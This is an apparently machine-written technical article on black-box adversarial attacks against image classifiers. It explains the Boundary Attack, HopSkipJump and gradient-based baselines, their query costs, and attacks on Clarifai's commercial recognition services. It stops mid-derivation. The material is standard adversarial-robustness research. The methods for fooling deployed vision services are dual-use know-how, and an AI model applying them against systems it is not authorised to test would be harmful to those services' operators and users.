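# Black-box adversarial attacks without the target's gradients: the Boundary Attack, AdvGAN and the comparison with gradient-based attacks

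## Adversarial examples and what the attacker can observe

An adversarial example is an input changed, usually only slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output or one the attacker chose. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives a typical example in which the network VGG-19 correctly labels a photograph of a tiger cat, but labels it "bus" after small, specific changes to the pixel values. Researchers demonstrated this weakness in image-recognition networks in 2013, though *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) notes that some people date the field to 2004, when the attacks were on email spam filters.

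Gradient-based attacks find such a change most directly. They follow the gradient, the vector of derivatives that describes how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. A neural network is differentiable nearly everywhere, so anyone who has its weights (the numbers set by training) can compute the gradient and move every pixel in the harmful direction. An outsider attacking somebody else's system doesn't have the weights and so cannot compute it. Two well-known alternatives for the outsider are the Boundary Attack, which searches using only the model's responses to chosen inputs, and AdvGAN, which trains a second network to produce the changes. Both are called black-box attacks, but they differ greatly in how far they avoid using gradients.

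### The formal definition, and what 4/255 means

Write $x$ for the original image, a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, $y$ for its correct label, and $f$ for the target model, the one under attack. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$. In the definition that Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, use for their benchmark of black-box attacks, the result must satisfy

$$f(x+\delta)\neq y \;\;\text{(untargeted)} \quad\text{or}\quad f(x+\delta)=t \;\;\text{(targeted)}, \qquad \text{with } \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon .$$

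An untargeted attacker is content with any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants the particular label $t$. The number $\varepsilon$ is the norm budget, the largest perturbation allowed, and it means nothing until one says how to measure size. Two norms dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| .$$

L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. L-infinity is the largest change to any single value, however many values change.

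Inception-v3, a standard classifier for the ImageNet collection of photographs, takes colour images 299 pixels square. Each image consists of 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 numbers, which an ordinary image file stores as whole numbers from 0 to 255. An L-infinity budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change all of these numbers at once, each by up to four steps in either direction. A pixel with red, green and blue values (120, 64, 200) may become (124, 60, 204), but not (125, 64, 200). Four steps are about 1.6% of the full range. The budget can't be much smaller, because an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observe in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

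If the attacker uses the full allowance everywhere, the L2 norm of the perturbation is $\tfrac{4}{255}\sqrt{268{,}203}\approx 8.1$. If the attacker instead changes a single value from 0 to 1, the L2 norm is only 1, but the L-infinity norm is also 1, about 64 times the budget. So a perturbation can be small by one measure and far over the limit by the other. Neither measure accurately models what people notice, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) decline to say which measure is best in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

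Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why four steps can be enough to change a classifier's label from cat to bus. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ the number of inputs. The budget $\varepsilon$ stays fixed while $n$ can reach hundreds of thousands, so changes too small to notice add up to a large shift. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. They hypothesize that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

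### Four levels of access

An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights and compute exact gradients. Developers have this access to their own models, and anyone has it to a model whose weights are public. For example, the Keras library comes with pretrained versions of VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3.

With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, and how much these reveal varies a good deal. Some systems return confidence scores, which may be a probability for each class or the logits, the raw numbers that the network converts into probabilities. An online tagging service that prints a percentage beside each label reveals scores, even if it does so only for its top few labels. Scores let the attacker detect small progress. If a slight change to an image lowers the probability of "tiger cat" from 0.93 to 0.91, the attacker knows that the change helped.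 Attacks that rely on this information are called score-based.

An attacker learns far less from a system that returns only its final decision. Nearly every small change to the input leaves the label unchanged, so the attacker learns something only on crossing the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the label switches. Brendel and colleagues judged in 2017 that deployed systems rarely expose scores, and they gave autonomous cars as an example of a system where an attacker would have to work from decisions. They also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, a company that offers image recognition over the web, one for recognising brands and the other for celebrities. Attacks that use only the final decision are label-only attacks, though many papers call them "decision-based" or "hard-label".

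Score-based and label-only attackers both pay in queries, a query being one input sent to the target and the answer that comes back. At the last level the attacker sends no queries before the attempt itself. This is the position of a stranger who gets one try at a face-recognition gate. Such an attacker can still compute a perturbation on a substitute model $f'$ of their own and hope that it carries over:

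$$\delta=\arg\max_{\|z\|_p\le\varepsilon} L\big(f'(x+z),\,y\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model becomes more wrong about the label $y$. This is a transfer attack. According to Zheng and colleagues it can work even when the two models have very different architectures, as long as they perform the same task.

The four levels are not quite in order of decreasing access. A transfer attacker needs a substitute model, and so either a ready-made model for the same task or data to train one, while a label-only attacker needs neither. The description "no queries" also needs qualifying, because in the original substitute-model attack, as Mahmood and Rathbun describe it, the attacker first queried the target to label the substitute's training data.

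### The gradient-based yardsticks

Researchers usually judge a black-box attack by how close it comes to attacks with full access, and four of these recur throughout the literature.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. It uses only the sign of each derivative, so every value moves by exactly $\varepsilon$. For a linear model this is the worst possible perturbation within the L-infinity budget, and for a deep network it is a rough guess at it. Rough guesses can go a long way: on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, FGSM with a generous $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 made one undefended network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

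Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{k},y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ pulls any value that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better. (They grant that isolated, much worse points could exist. Their experiments suggest only that gradient methods have trouble finding them.)

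DeepFool starts from geometry. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, begin with a linear classifier for two classes, $g(x)=w^\top x+b$, whose label is the sign of $g$. The shortest way across the boundary is then the perpendicular:

$$r=-\frac{g(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w .$$

For example, if $g(x)=2$ and $\|w\|_2=4$, the boundary is 0.5 away. For a real network, the method replaces $w$ with the gradient at the current point, takes the step, and repeats until the label changes. A final overshoot of 2% moves the point across the boundary. With many classes, the method estimates the distance to each rival class $k$ as $|g_k-g_y|/\|\nabla g_k-\nabla g_y\|_2$, where $y$ is the model's original label, and steps towards the nearest. The procedure is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. Still, on the ImageNet classifier CaffeNet, its perturbations averaged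 0.27% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 3.5% for FGSM. It took 510 milliseconds per image, while FGSM took 50.

The Carlini-Wagner attack spends far more computation. In its L2 form it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot h(x+\delta), \qquad h(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\;-\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z$ denotes the logits. The term $h$ is positive as long as some other class outscores the target class $t$, and with $\kappa=0$ it falls to zero when $t$ draws level. A larger $\kappa$ demands a more confident mistake. To keep pixels valid, the attacker writes $x+\delta=\tfrac12(\tanh w+1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimises over $w$. The constant $c$ needs care. On MNIST a closely related objective rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but with larger perturbations than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest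 $c$ that works. When they compared versions of their objective they used 20 rounds of that search with 10,000 gradient steps in each, or 200,000 steps for one image against FGSM's one.

### Smallest perturbation or fixed budget

These four attacks don't all solve the same problem. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_p \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; f(x+\delta)\neq y ,$$

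or $f(x+\delta)=t$ in the targeted case. FGSM and PGD take the budget as given and do as much damage as they can inside it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls the former "minimum-norm" and the latter "minimum-confidence" attacks.

In theory, an exact solution to the smallest-perturbation problem also solves the fixed-budget problem for every budget. Suppose three correctly classified images have smallest successful perturbations of 1/255, 3/255 and 9/255. Two withstand attack at a budget of 2/255, and only one does at 4/255. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) bases its evaluation on the curve of surviving images against budget, and shows why a single point on it can mislead. Moving the L2 budget away from the reference value in RobustBench, a public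 ranking of defended models, shifted the rank of 17 defences on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 by at least five places.

The distance an attack reports is only an upper bound on the true minimum, so a model that withstands the attack may be robust, or the attack may be weak. Results from fixed-budget attacks such as PGD also can't be compared directly with those from smallest-perturbation attacks such as Carlini-Wagner. PGD doesn't minimize distance within its budget, so its average distance looks poor next to Carlini-Wagner's. A Carlini-Wagner perturbation with a tiny L2 norm may be concentrated on a few pixels and exceed a per-pixel limit of 4/255. Some conversion is possible. Brendel and colleagues turned FGSM into a smallest-perturbation attack by searching for the smallest $\varepsilon$ that still changed the label.

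Mahmood and Rathbun give an example of two success rates that don't show which attack is stronger, because they are based on different definitions of success. Against Inception-v3, the reported success rate was 92.2% for one score-based attack, Square, and 100% for another, ZO-ADMM. Square's rate includes only wrong labels obtained within a norm budget, while ZO-ADMM's includes any wrong label. Square may well be the stronger attack despite its lower rate.

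### How to count success and cost

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal within its budgets. Mahmood and Rathbun list three possible conditions for success: the label is wrong, the number of queries stays under a limit, and the perturbation stays under a limit. Papers differ in which conditions they enforce and in which inputs they include in the denominator. An image that the model already misclassifies would count as a success without any attack, so *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses only images that the model classifies correctly.

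Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack at a given budget. If a model has 80% ordinary accuracy and an attack makes it misclassify three quarters of the inputs it had classified correctly, its robust accuracy is 20%.

The usual summary for smallest-perturbation attacks is a median distance. Brendel and colleagues take the median over images of the squared L2 norm divided by the number of input values, so halving the distance cuts their score to a quarter. A mean over successful attacks is riskier when some attacks fail, because it leaves out the images that were hard to attack. In one of Carlini and Wagner's tests on the hardest target classes, one objective function had a mean L2 distance of 2.93 but succeeded on only 18% of images, while another had a mean of 6.03 and succeeded on all of them.

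Query counts have the same trouble. Here are two invented attacks on three images, each with a limit of 10,000 queries per image:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Mean, successes only | Mean, failures as 10,000 | Median, failures as 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 100 | fails | fails | 100 | 6,700 | 10,000 |
| Attack B | 100 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 2,700 | 2,700 | 2,000 |

Attack B does at least as well on every image, yet its mean query count over successes is 27 times as high. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) warns that this mean is misleading for attacks with low success rates, and also reports the mean over all images. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) counts every failure as 10,000 queries in its supplement, as the table does. But the mean then depends on the query limit, and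 the median equals the limit whenever an attack fails on more than half of the images. A curve of success rate against queries avoids both problems.

Scionis and colleagues count every forward and backward pass through the model as a query. A backward pass computes gradients, which a black-box attacker can't access, so their query budgets aren't comparable to those in the black-box literature.

### Where the gradients come from

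The access levels describe what the attacker can see of the target. An attacker who can't see the target's gradients can still use gradients from another source.

| Source of the gradient | What the attacker needs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The target model | Its weights | FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner; AdvGAN in its white-box form |
| A substitute model | A model for the same task, or data to train one | Transfer attacks; AdvGAN in its black-box form |
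| An estimate from queries | Usually scores | ZOO, ZO-NGD |
| Nowhere | Scores or labels | Square (scores); the Boundary Attack (labels) |

The estimate in the third row works by trial. The attacker nudges the input in $R$ random directions $u_j$, each time by a small amount $\mu$, and records how a loss computed from the scores responds:

$$\widehat{\nabla}L(x)=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R}\frac{L(x+\mu u_j)-L(x)}{\mu}\,u_j .$$

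Directions that raise the loss a lot get a large weight in the average. Mahmood and Rathbun give this formula for ZO-NGD. Each step takes $R+1$ queries, whereas a white-box attacker needs a single backward pass.

In 2017, Brendel and colleagues described score-based attacks in general as numerical estimates of the gradient. Square, a score-based attack from 2019, doesn't estimate a gradient. It adds randomly placed coloured squares to the image and keeps each one that brings the model closer to an error. The Boundary Attack needs only the model's predicted label. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves in random steps towards the original, keeping only the steps after which the label is still wrong. Because it uses no gradient, whether exact, estimated or taken from another model, it is also useful against gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless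 to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist nearby.

AdvGAN belongs elsewhere in the table because its generator network is trained with gradients that flow back through a classifier. Once trained, the generator turns an image into a perturbation in a single pass, without computing gradients. The classifier used in training is the target in the white-box form and a substitute in the black-box form, so the black-box attack needs the substitute's gradients but not the target's.

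## The Boundary Attack step by step

The Boundary Attack starts with an image that the model already labels differently from the original and moves it towards the original, whereas most attacks start at the original and perturb it until the label changes. The starting image is therefore already adversarial if only the label matters, and further queries only make the perturbation smaller.

### The starting image

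For an untargeted attack, Brendel and colleagues set every pixel of the starting image at random, and try again if the model gives it the original image's label. The random image counts as adversarial only because its label differs from the original's, not because the model has made a mistake. For a targeted attack, they start from a real image of the target class. In one of their examples, the goal is a picture of a tiger cat that the model labels as a Dalmatian, so the search begins with a photograph of a Dalmatian.

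Foolbox, the Python library that contains the reference implementation, starts its untargeted attacks somewhat closer to the original. It blends in random noise, a little more each time, until the label changes. The blend is already adversarial, but because the search followed a single random direction, the perturbation is very visible and orders of magnitude larger than those of established attacks. The decision boundary is much closer to the original in other places, which the attacker has to find using only the model's labels.

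### One step of the search

Let $x$ be the original image, $\tilde x$ the current adversarial image, and $D=\|\tilde x-x\|_2$ the distance between them. Then $\tilde x$ lies on a sphere of radius $D$ around $x$. The attack first moves sideways along this sphere and then slightly inwards. The parameters $a$ and $b$ set the lengths of the sideways and inward moves, respectively, as fractions of $D$.

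1. Draw a random value for every pixel from a normal distribution, remove the part that points towards or away from $x$, and scale what is left to length $aD$. Call the result $\eta$.
2. Add $\eta$ to $\tilde x$ and pull the sum back onto the sphere:

$$p = x+\frac{\tilde x+\eta-x}{\sqrt{1+a^2}} .$$

3. Query $p$. If it is no longer adversarial, discard it and return to the first step.
4. Otherwise move towards the original: $q = x+(1-b)(p-x)$.
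5. Query $q$. If it is still adversarial, it becomes the new $\tilde x$. If not, $\tilde x$ stays where it was.

The square root comes from the Pythagorean theorem and also appears in the code of ARES, another attack library. With $D=10$ and $a=1\%$, the sideways move has length 0.1. It runs at right angles to the radius, so it ends at a distance of $\sqrt{10^2+0.1^2}\approx 10.0005$, and the division brings the point back to 10. An inward move with $b=1\%$ then ends at 9.9. These lengths are slightly inexact because the attack clips any pixel value that leaves the valid range.

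Only the inward move brings the adversarial image closer to the original. Without the sideways move, the image would go straight to the boundary and stop there. Moving sideways lets the search look for a point where the boundary is closer to the original.

This procedure is a form of rejection sampling, in which a random change is proposed and kept only if it passes a test. The attack uses rejected candidates only to adjust the step sizes, and they don't influence the next random direction. Brendel and colleagues suggest that later versions could learn from the recent history of accepted and rejected proposals.

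### How the step sizes adapt

The right size for the sideways step depends on how strongly the boundary curves near the current image. The attacker can't see this curvature but can estimate it from the share of sideways moves that stay adversarial. A smooth boundary is nearly flat up close, so when the image sits right beside it, about half of all short moves in random directions stay on the adversarial side. A pass rate near 50% therefore indicates that the step is short enough for the boundary to be treated as flat. If the rate falls well below that, the attack reduces $a$. At 50% or above, it increases $a$ to move farther with each step.

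The attack adjusts the inward step $b$ by a similar rule with a lower threshold. It reduces $b$ when too few complete moves, sideways and inward together, succeed. Brendel and colleagues give 25% as an example of this threshold. They consider the attack converged when $b$ shrinks to zero.

The Foolbox implementation starts both steps at 1% and adapts them by multiplying or dividing by 1.5. It stops when the inward step falls below $10^{-7}$, which takes 29 consecutive reductions from the starting value. The ARES implementation enlarges its steps when more than half of recent attempts pass and shrinks them when fewer than a fifth do. The attacker has little to tune, since the starting values matter less once the steps begin to adapt.

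### What rejections add

Suppose the distance is 10 and the inward step stays at 1%. Each accepted step multiplies the distance by 0.99, so after $n$ of them it is $10\times0.99^n$. It reaches 5 when

$$n=\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln 0.99}\approx 69 .$$

Rejected steps use queries too. If half of the sideways moves pass, and half of the inward moves that follow also pass, the overall success rate is the 25% above. Four attempts then use four queries for sideways moves and two for inward moves, and one attempt succeeds. That makes six queries per accepted step and about 414 to halve the distance.

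The number of queries rises quickly as the inward step shrinks. With a step of 0.1%, halving the distance takes 693 accepted steps, or about 4,200 queries at the same pass rates. With a step of 0.01%, it takes about 41,600 queries. The attack has to reduce this step as it approaches the original image, so most of its queries go into the last small improvements.

### Distances compared with gradient-based attacks

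Brendel and colleagues compared the attack with FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on five networks. For MNIST and CIFAR-10 they used the same nine-layer networks as Carlini and Wagner and 1,000 randomly drawn validation images each. For ImageNet they took VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 and used 250 images. The scores below are median squared L2 distances per input value, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better for the attacker. These are the untargeted results:

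| Attack | MNIST (×10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (×10⁻⁶) | VGG-19 (×10⁻⁸) | ResNet-50 (×10⁻⁸) | Inception-v3 (×10⁻⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42 | 25 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| DeepFool | 4.3 | 5.8 | 19 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2.2 | 7.5 | 57 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 5.6 | 29 | 10 | 6.5 |

The Boundary Attack beats FGSM everywhere. It beats Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10 and all three ImageNet networks but loses to it on MNIST. It beats DeepFool on MNIST and loses to it on every ImageNet network. On CIFAR-10 it is slightly ahead of DeepFool (5.6 to 5.8), but no measure of spread is given, so it is unclear whether the gap is meaningful.

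When the Boundary Attack has a smaller median perturbation than Carlini-Wagner, Carlini-Wagner stopped short of the smallest perturbation available on at least some images, even though it can follow the exact gradient. Brendel and colleagues left all of Carlini-Wagner's settings at their defaults. In Foolbox's version, the defaults allow nine rounds of search for the constant $c$ with up to 10,000 steps in each, while Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds when they compared objectives. More rounds or better settings might have closed the gap. The comparison still shows that label-only access was enough to match a strong gradient-based attack as people commonly ran it, if the number of queries is ignored.

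The Boundary Attack did worse than the gradient-based attack in every comparison where the goal was a specific wrong label. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the target was the next class in the list. On VGG-19, it was a random class, and both attacks used the same one.

| Targeted test | Carlini-Wagner | Boundary Attack | Ratio of L2 distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (×10⁻³) | 4.8 | 6.5 | 1.16 |
| CIFAR-10 (×10⁻⁶) | 30 | 33 | 1.05 |
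| VGG-19 (×10⁻⁸) | 570 | 990 | 1.32 |

The scores are squared distances, so the last column gives the square root of their ratio. Bethge, in *2.1 Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, summarises all these results by saying that the median perturbation was always within a factor of two of the best attack's. In plain L2 distance the gap is smaller, and the largest ratio in either table is 1.32, on VGG-19.

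Some of these distances are too small to matter in practice. A score of $6.5\times10^{-8}$ on Inception-v3 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 0.00025 per value, or a fifteenth of one step in an 8-bit image. If the perturbation is spread at all evenly, saving the image as an ordinary file would round most of it away. The last part of the search therefore helps measure how close the boundary is, but is much less useful to an attacker who wants to upload the image.

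### 1.2 million queries, or a few thousand

To measure cost, Brendel and colleagues counted forward passes (predictions) and backward passes (gradients) through ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | about 7 | about 37 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Boundary Attack | 1,200,000 | 0 |

DeepFool needs more backward than forward passes because it computes a gradient for each rival class it considers. It used 44 passes in total and found smaller perturbations on this network than either of the other two attacks.

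Running 1.2 million forward passes is a nuisance on the attacker's own hardware, but it is a serious obstacle when each pass is a query to someone else's service. At an assumed rate of ten queries a second, the attack would take about 33 hours for one image.

Few attackers need to wait that long. Brendel and colleagues recorded the mean squared difference from the original at several points during one untargeted attack. The last two columns convert their figures into root-mean-square change per value and time at the same assumed rate.

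| Queries | Mean squared difference | Change per value, in 8-bit steps | Time at 10 queries a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹ | 95 | 0 |
| 1,053 | 8.0 × 10⁻³ | 23 | 2 minutes |
| 1,828 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 | 3 minutes |
| 8,272 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 | 14 minutes |
| 42,213 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.6 | 70 minutes |
| 200,667 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.3 | 5.6 hours |

After about 8,000 queries the typical change is under two steps out of 255, which is very hard to see. In the targeted attack on the tiger cat, after around 10,000 queries people would clearly recognise a cat and see no trace of the Dalmatian, but the model still labelled the picture a Dalmatian.

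The attack takes 1.2 million queries to converge, but an attacker who only wants an inconspicuous image needs perhaps a hundredth as many. Foolbox's defaults also stop the attack much sooner. The current version allows 25,000 steps, and an older one, documented in Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks*, allowed 5,000 iterations with up to 25 trials in each. Running the library with these defaults therefore gives a shorter, and probably weaker, attack than the one that produced the published distances.

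### Why progress flattens out

In that recorded attack, halving the distance took about 400 queries between the second and third rows of the table. Over the next three intervals, the number of queries per halving rose to roughly 3,500, then 24,000, then 135,000.

A simplified picture of the boundary accounts for much of this. Suppose that the current image sits exactly on a flat boundary. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the straight line to the original and the perpendicular to the boundary. For small steps, a complete move stays adversarial only if

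$$b+\frac{a^2}{2}\;\le\; a\,u\,\tan\theta .$$

The term $a^2/2$ is the slight inward shift from pulling the point back onto the sphere. The number $u$ measures how well the random sideways direction lines up with the best one. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a direction that makes no difference and negative for one that leads the wrong way. In an image with $d$ values, the size of $u$ for a random direction is typically about $1/\sqrt d$. For Inception-v3 that is about 1/518, so very little of a random sideways move goes in the best direction.

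With $\theta=45°$ and $u=1/518$, a sideways step of 1% fails even without an inward step, because $a^2/2$ already exceeds the right-hand side. A sideways step of 0.1% passes but allows an inward step of only about 0.00014% of the distance. This calculation is a better guide to the late stage of a run than to the early stage. Real boundaries curve, and early on the image is usually not right at the boundary, so the first few thousand queries make far more progress than the calculation allows.

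As the image approaches the closest point on the boundary, $\theta$ goes to zero, and so the right-hand side does too. Both step sizes then have to shrink until the attack stops.

### Two commercial services

Brendel and colleagues attacked two Clarifai models, one that recognised more than 500 brands and another that recognised more than 10,000 celebrities. They took photographs with a clearly visible logo or face, cropped them to a square, shrank them to 100 × 100 pixels and checked that the service identified each one correctly. Clarifai returned confidence scores as well as names, but the attack used only the top name. It succeeded if the service reported a different brand or person, or none, for the altered image.

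These models were harder to attack than VGG-19. For a few images, such as the Shell and SAP logos, the score fell to around $10^{-7}$, as it had on ImageNet. Most ended between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$, at least ten thousand times larger. Since the score is a squared distance, the perturbation was at least a hundred times larger, with a root-mean-square change of 8 to 25 steps per value instead of a fraction of a step. Some images had slightly noticeable noise, but Brendel and colleagues judged most to be close to indistinguishable from the originals.

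The test shows that the method works on a deployed system whose weights and training data the attacker has never seen. It doesn't show how reliably, because the paper describes several samples and displays five for each model but reports no success rate or query count. The larger perturbations could mean that Clarifai's models were more robust or that the attack stopped long before convergence, and the published results aren't enough to tell which.

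### Any yes-or-no test will do

The algorithm queries the model only to check whether a candidate is still adversarial, and never uses the size of an error or a gradient. The attacker can therefore replace "the label is wrong" with any other yes-or-no test, as long as they have an image that passes it to start from. Brendel and colleagues list several: the model gives a particular wrong label, the correct label drops out of the top $k$ guesses, or a confidence score crosses a threshold. For speech recognition, the test could be whether the transcript contains more than a certain share of wrong words.

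A gradient-based attack can't use most of these tests directly. A transcript's word-error rate, for example, changes in jumps and has no useful derivative, so the attacker has to find a smooth loss that behaves similarly. The Boundary Attack can use the tests directly because it needs only the model's decisions, not its gradients. It therefore still worked on networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence that hides gradients but leaves the decisions mostly unchanged. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) note in *PopSkipJump* that label-only attacks could in principle be used on anything that can answer enough queries, even a person.

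The measure of distance is less flexible than the test. The sphere around the original is defined in the L2 norm, and ARES's implementation raises an error if the user asks for any other norm.

### Local minima and the choice of start

The search stops where the line to the original meets the boundary at a right angle and no nearby adversarial point is closer. A closer one may exist elsewhere, but the attack can't reach it because it never accepts a move away from the original.

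Brendel and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they ran the attack ten times on the same image. The runs ended in two places, five with scores near $4.5\times10^{-8}$ and five near $10^{-7}$. The second group was about 1.5 times as far from the original. They considered these distances similar and described the attack as very stable across starting points.

Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021), in *RamBoAttack*, found that the results of targeted attacks varied with the classes involved and the starting image. They tested many pairs of original and starting images from CIFAR-10, gave the attack 50,000 queries per pair, and counted a pair as a "hard case" if the L2 distance was still above 0.9. The median in Brendel and colleagues' targeted CIFAR-10 test works out at about 0.32, on a different network. Hard cases were much more common for some combinations of classes than for others.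 In an attack meant to turn a car into a "dog", the Boundary Attack did clearly better from one picture of a dog than from another. When Vo and colleagues tested 100 hard originals with ten starting images each, the final distance again depended heavily on the starting image. They know of no method for picking a good one in advance.

The two experiments used different starting images and stopping points, which makes their findings easier to reconcile. Images of random static are all much alike, whereas two photographs of dogs can differ greatly in the features that matter to a classifier. Vo and colleagues' 50,000 queries are also a small fraction of the 1.2 million that Brendel and colleagues needed for their runs to converge on ResNet-50. Some of the hard cases may be true local minima, and others may be attacks that were still slowly improving. The distinction hardly matters to an attacker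 with a limited number of queries, for whom Vo and colleagues' warning is more relevant.

### Random answers

The algorithm assumes the model always gives the same answer to the same image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't by replacing a small share of an MNIST classifier's answers with a different label chosen at random. For 500 images, they measured the distance from the original to the boundary along the direction the attack had found.

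| Share of random labels | Median distance, single queries | Median distance, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 5% | 15.58 | 15.60 |
| 10% | 15.84 | 15.90 |

When one answer in twenty is random, the result is about 34 times worse. Sending each query three times and taking the majority answer triples the number of queries, from about 27,500 to 82,700, and doesn't help.

The likely cause is that the attack never rechecks an image it has accepted. Suppose a candidate has crossed the boundary and the model's true answer is the original label. If a random label replaces that answer, the attack takes it as success and moves to an image that isn't adversarial. From there, nearly every unaltered answer leads to a rejection, and the moves the attack accepts are mostly further errors. A majority vote makes such errors rarer but doesn't eliminate them. If each answer is wrong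 5% of the time, at least two out of three are wrong about 0.7% of the time, which still allows up to 200 wrong decisions in a run of 27,500.

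## Label-only attacks that need fewer queries

The Boundary Attack makes little use of the moves it rejects. Later label-only attacks get more information from each query. They estimate the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary, search in fewer dimensions, search over directions instead of points, use the boundary's geometry, or use a substitute model to guide the search. Many combine several of these ideas.

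### HopSkipJump

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) became the standard successor to the Boundary Attack. It also starts from a misclassified image at a distance $D$ from the original $x$, then repeats three operations.

1. Return to the boundary by binary search. Query the midpoint of the line between the adversarial image and the original, keep the half whose two ends have different labels, and repeat until the remaining piece is a fraction $d^{-3/2}$ of the line. The adversarial end of that piece is the new boundary point $x_t$. For a colour image 224 pixels square, $d$ is 150,528 and the search takes 26 queries.
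2. Estimate the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Send $B$ probes $x_t+\delta u_b$, where each $u_b$ is a random direction of length 1, and record $\phi=+1$ if the probe is adversarial and $-1$ if it isn't. The estimate is

$$v=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t+\delta u_b)\,u_b .$$

3. Step into the adversarial region, to $x_t+\xi\,v/\|v\|_2$. In round $t$ the step length $\xi$ starts at $D/\sqrt t$, and the attack halves it until the result is adversarial.

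Failed probes are as useful as successful ones, because their directions enter the average with a minus sign. Chen and colleagues also subtract the mean label from each $\phi$. This reduces noise in the estimate when the point is slightly to one side of the boundary and most probes return the same answer. A version for the L-infinity norm uses only the signs of $v$, so it changes every pixel value by the same amount.

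HopSkipJump starts with $B=100$ and increases it with $\sqrt t$, so 1,000 queries allow about five steps on an ImageNet photograph. The Boundary Attack would attempt more than 600 moves with the same number of queries, so each HopSkipJump step has to be far better than a random one.

### How good the estimate is

Suppose $x_t$ lies exactly on the boundary, the boundary is flat nearby, and $n$ is its true unit normal, pointing into the adversarial region. A probe is then adversarial exactly when $n\cdot u_b>0$, so its label is the sign of $n\cdot u_b$.

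The part of $v$ along $n$ is the average of $|n\cdot u_b|$. In high dimensions $n\cdot u_b$ is close to normally distributed with standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$, so this average is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$. The rest of $v$ is an average of $B$ vectors of length nearly 1 in unrelated directions, and its length is about $1/\sqrt B$. As long as $B$ is much smaller than $d$, the second part dominates the length of $v$, and the cosine of the angle between $v$ and $n$ is

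$$\cos\angle(v,n)\approx\frac{\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}}{1/\sqrt B}=\sqrt{\frac{2B}{\pi d}} .$$

An attacker who could see exact score changes would weight each direction by $n\cdot u_b$ instead of its sign. The component along $n$ is then $1/d$ on average, the rest has length about $1/\sqrt{dB}$, and the cosine is $\sqrt{B/d}$.

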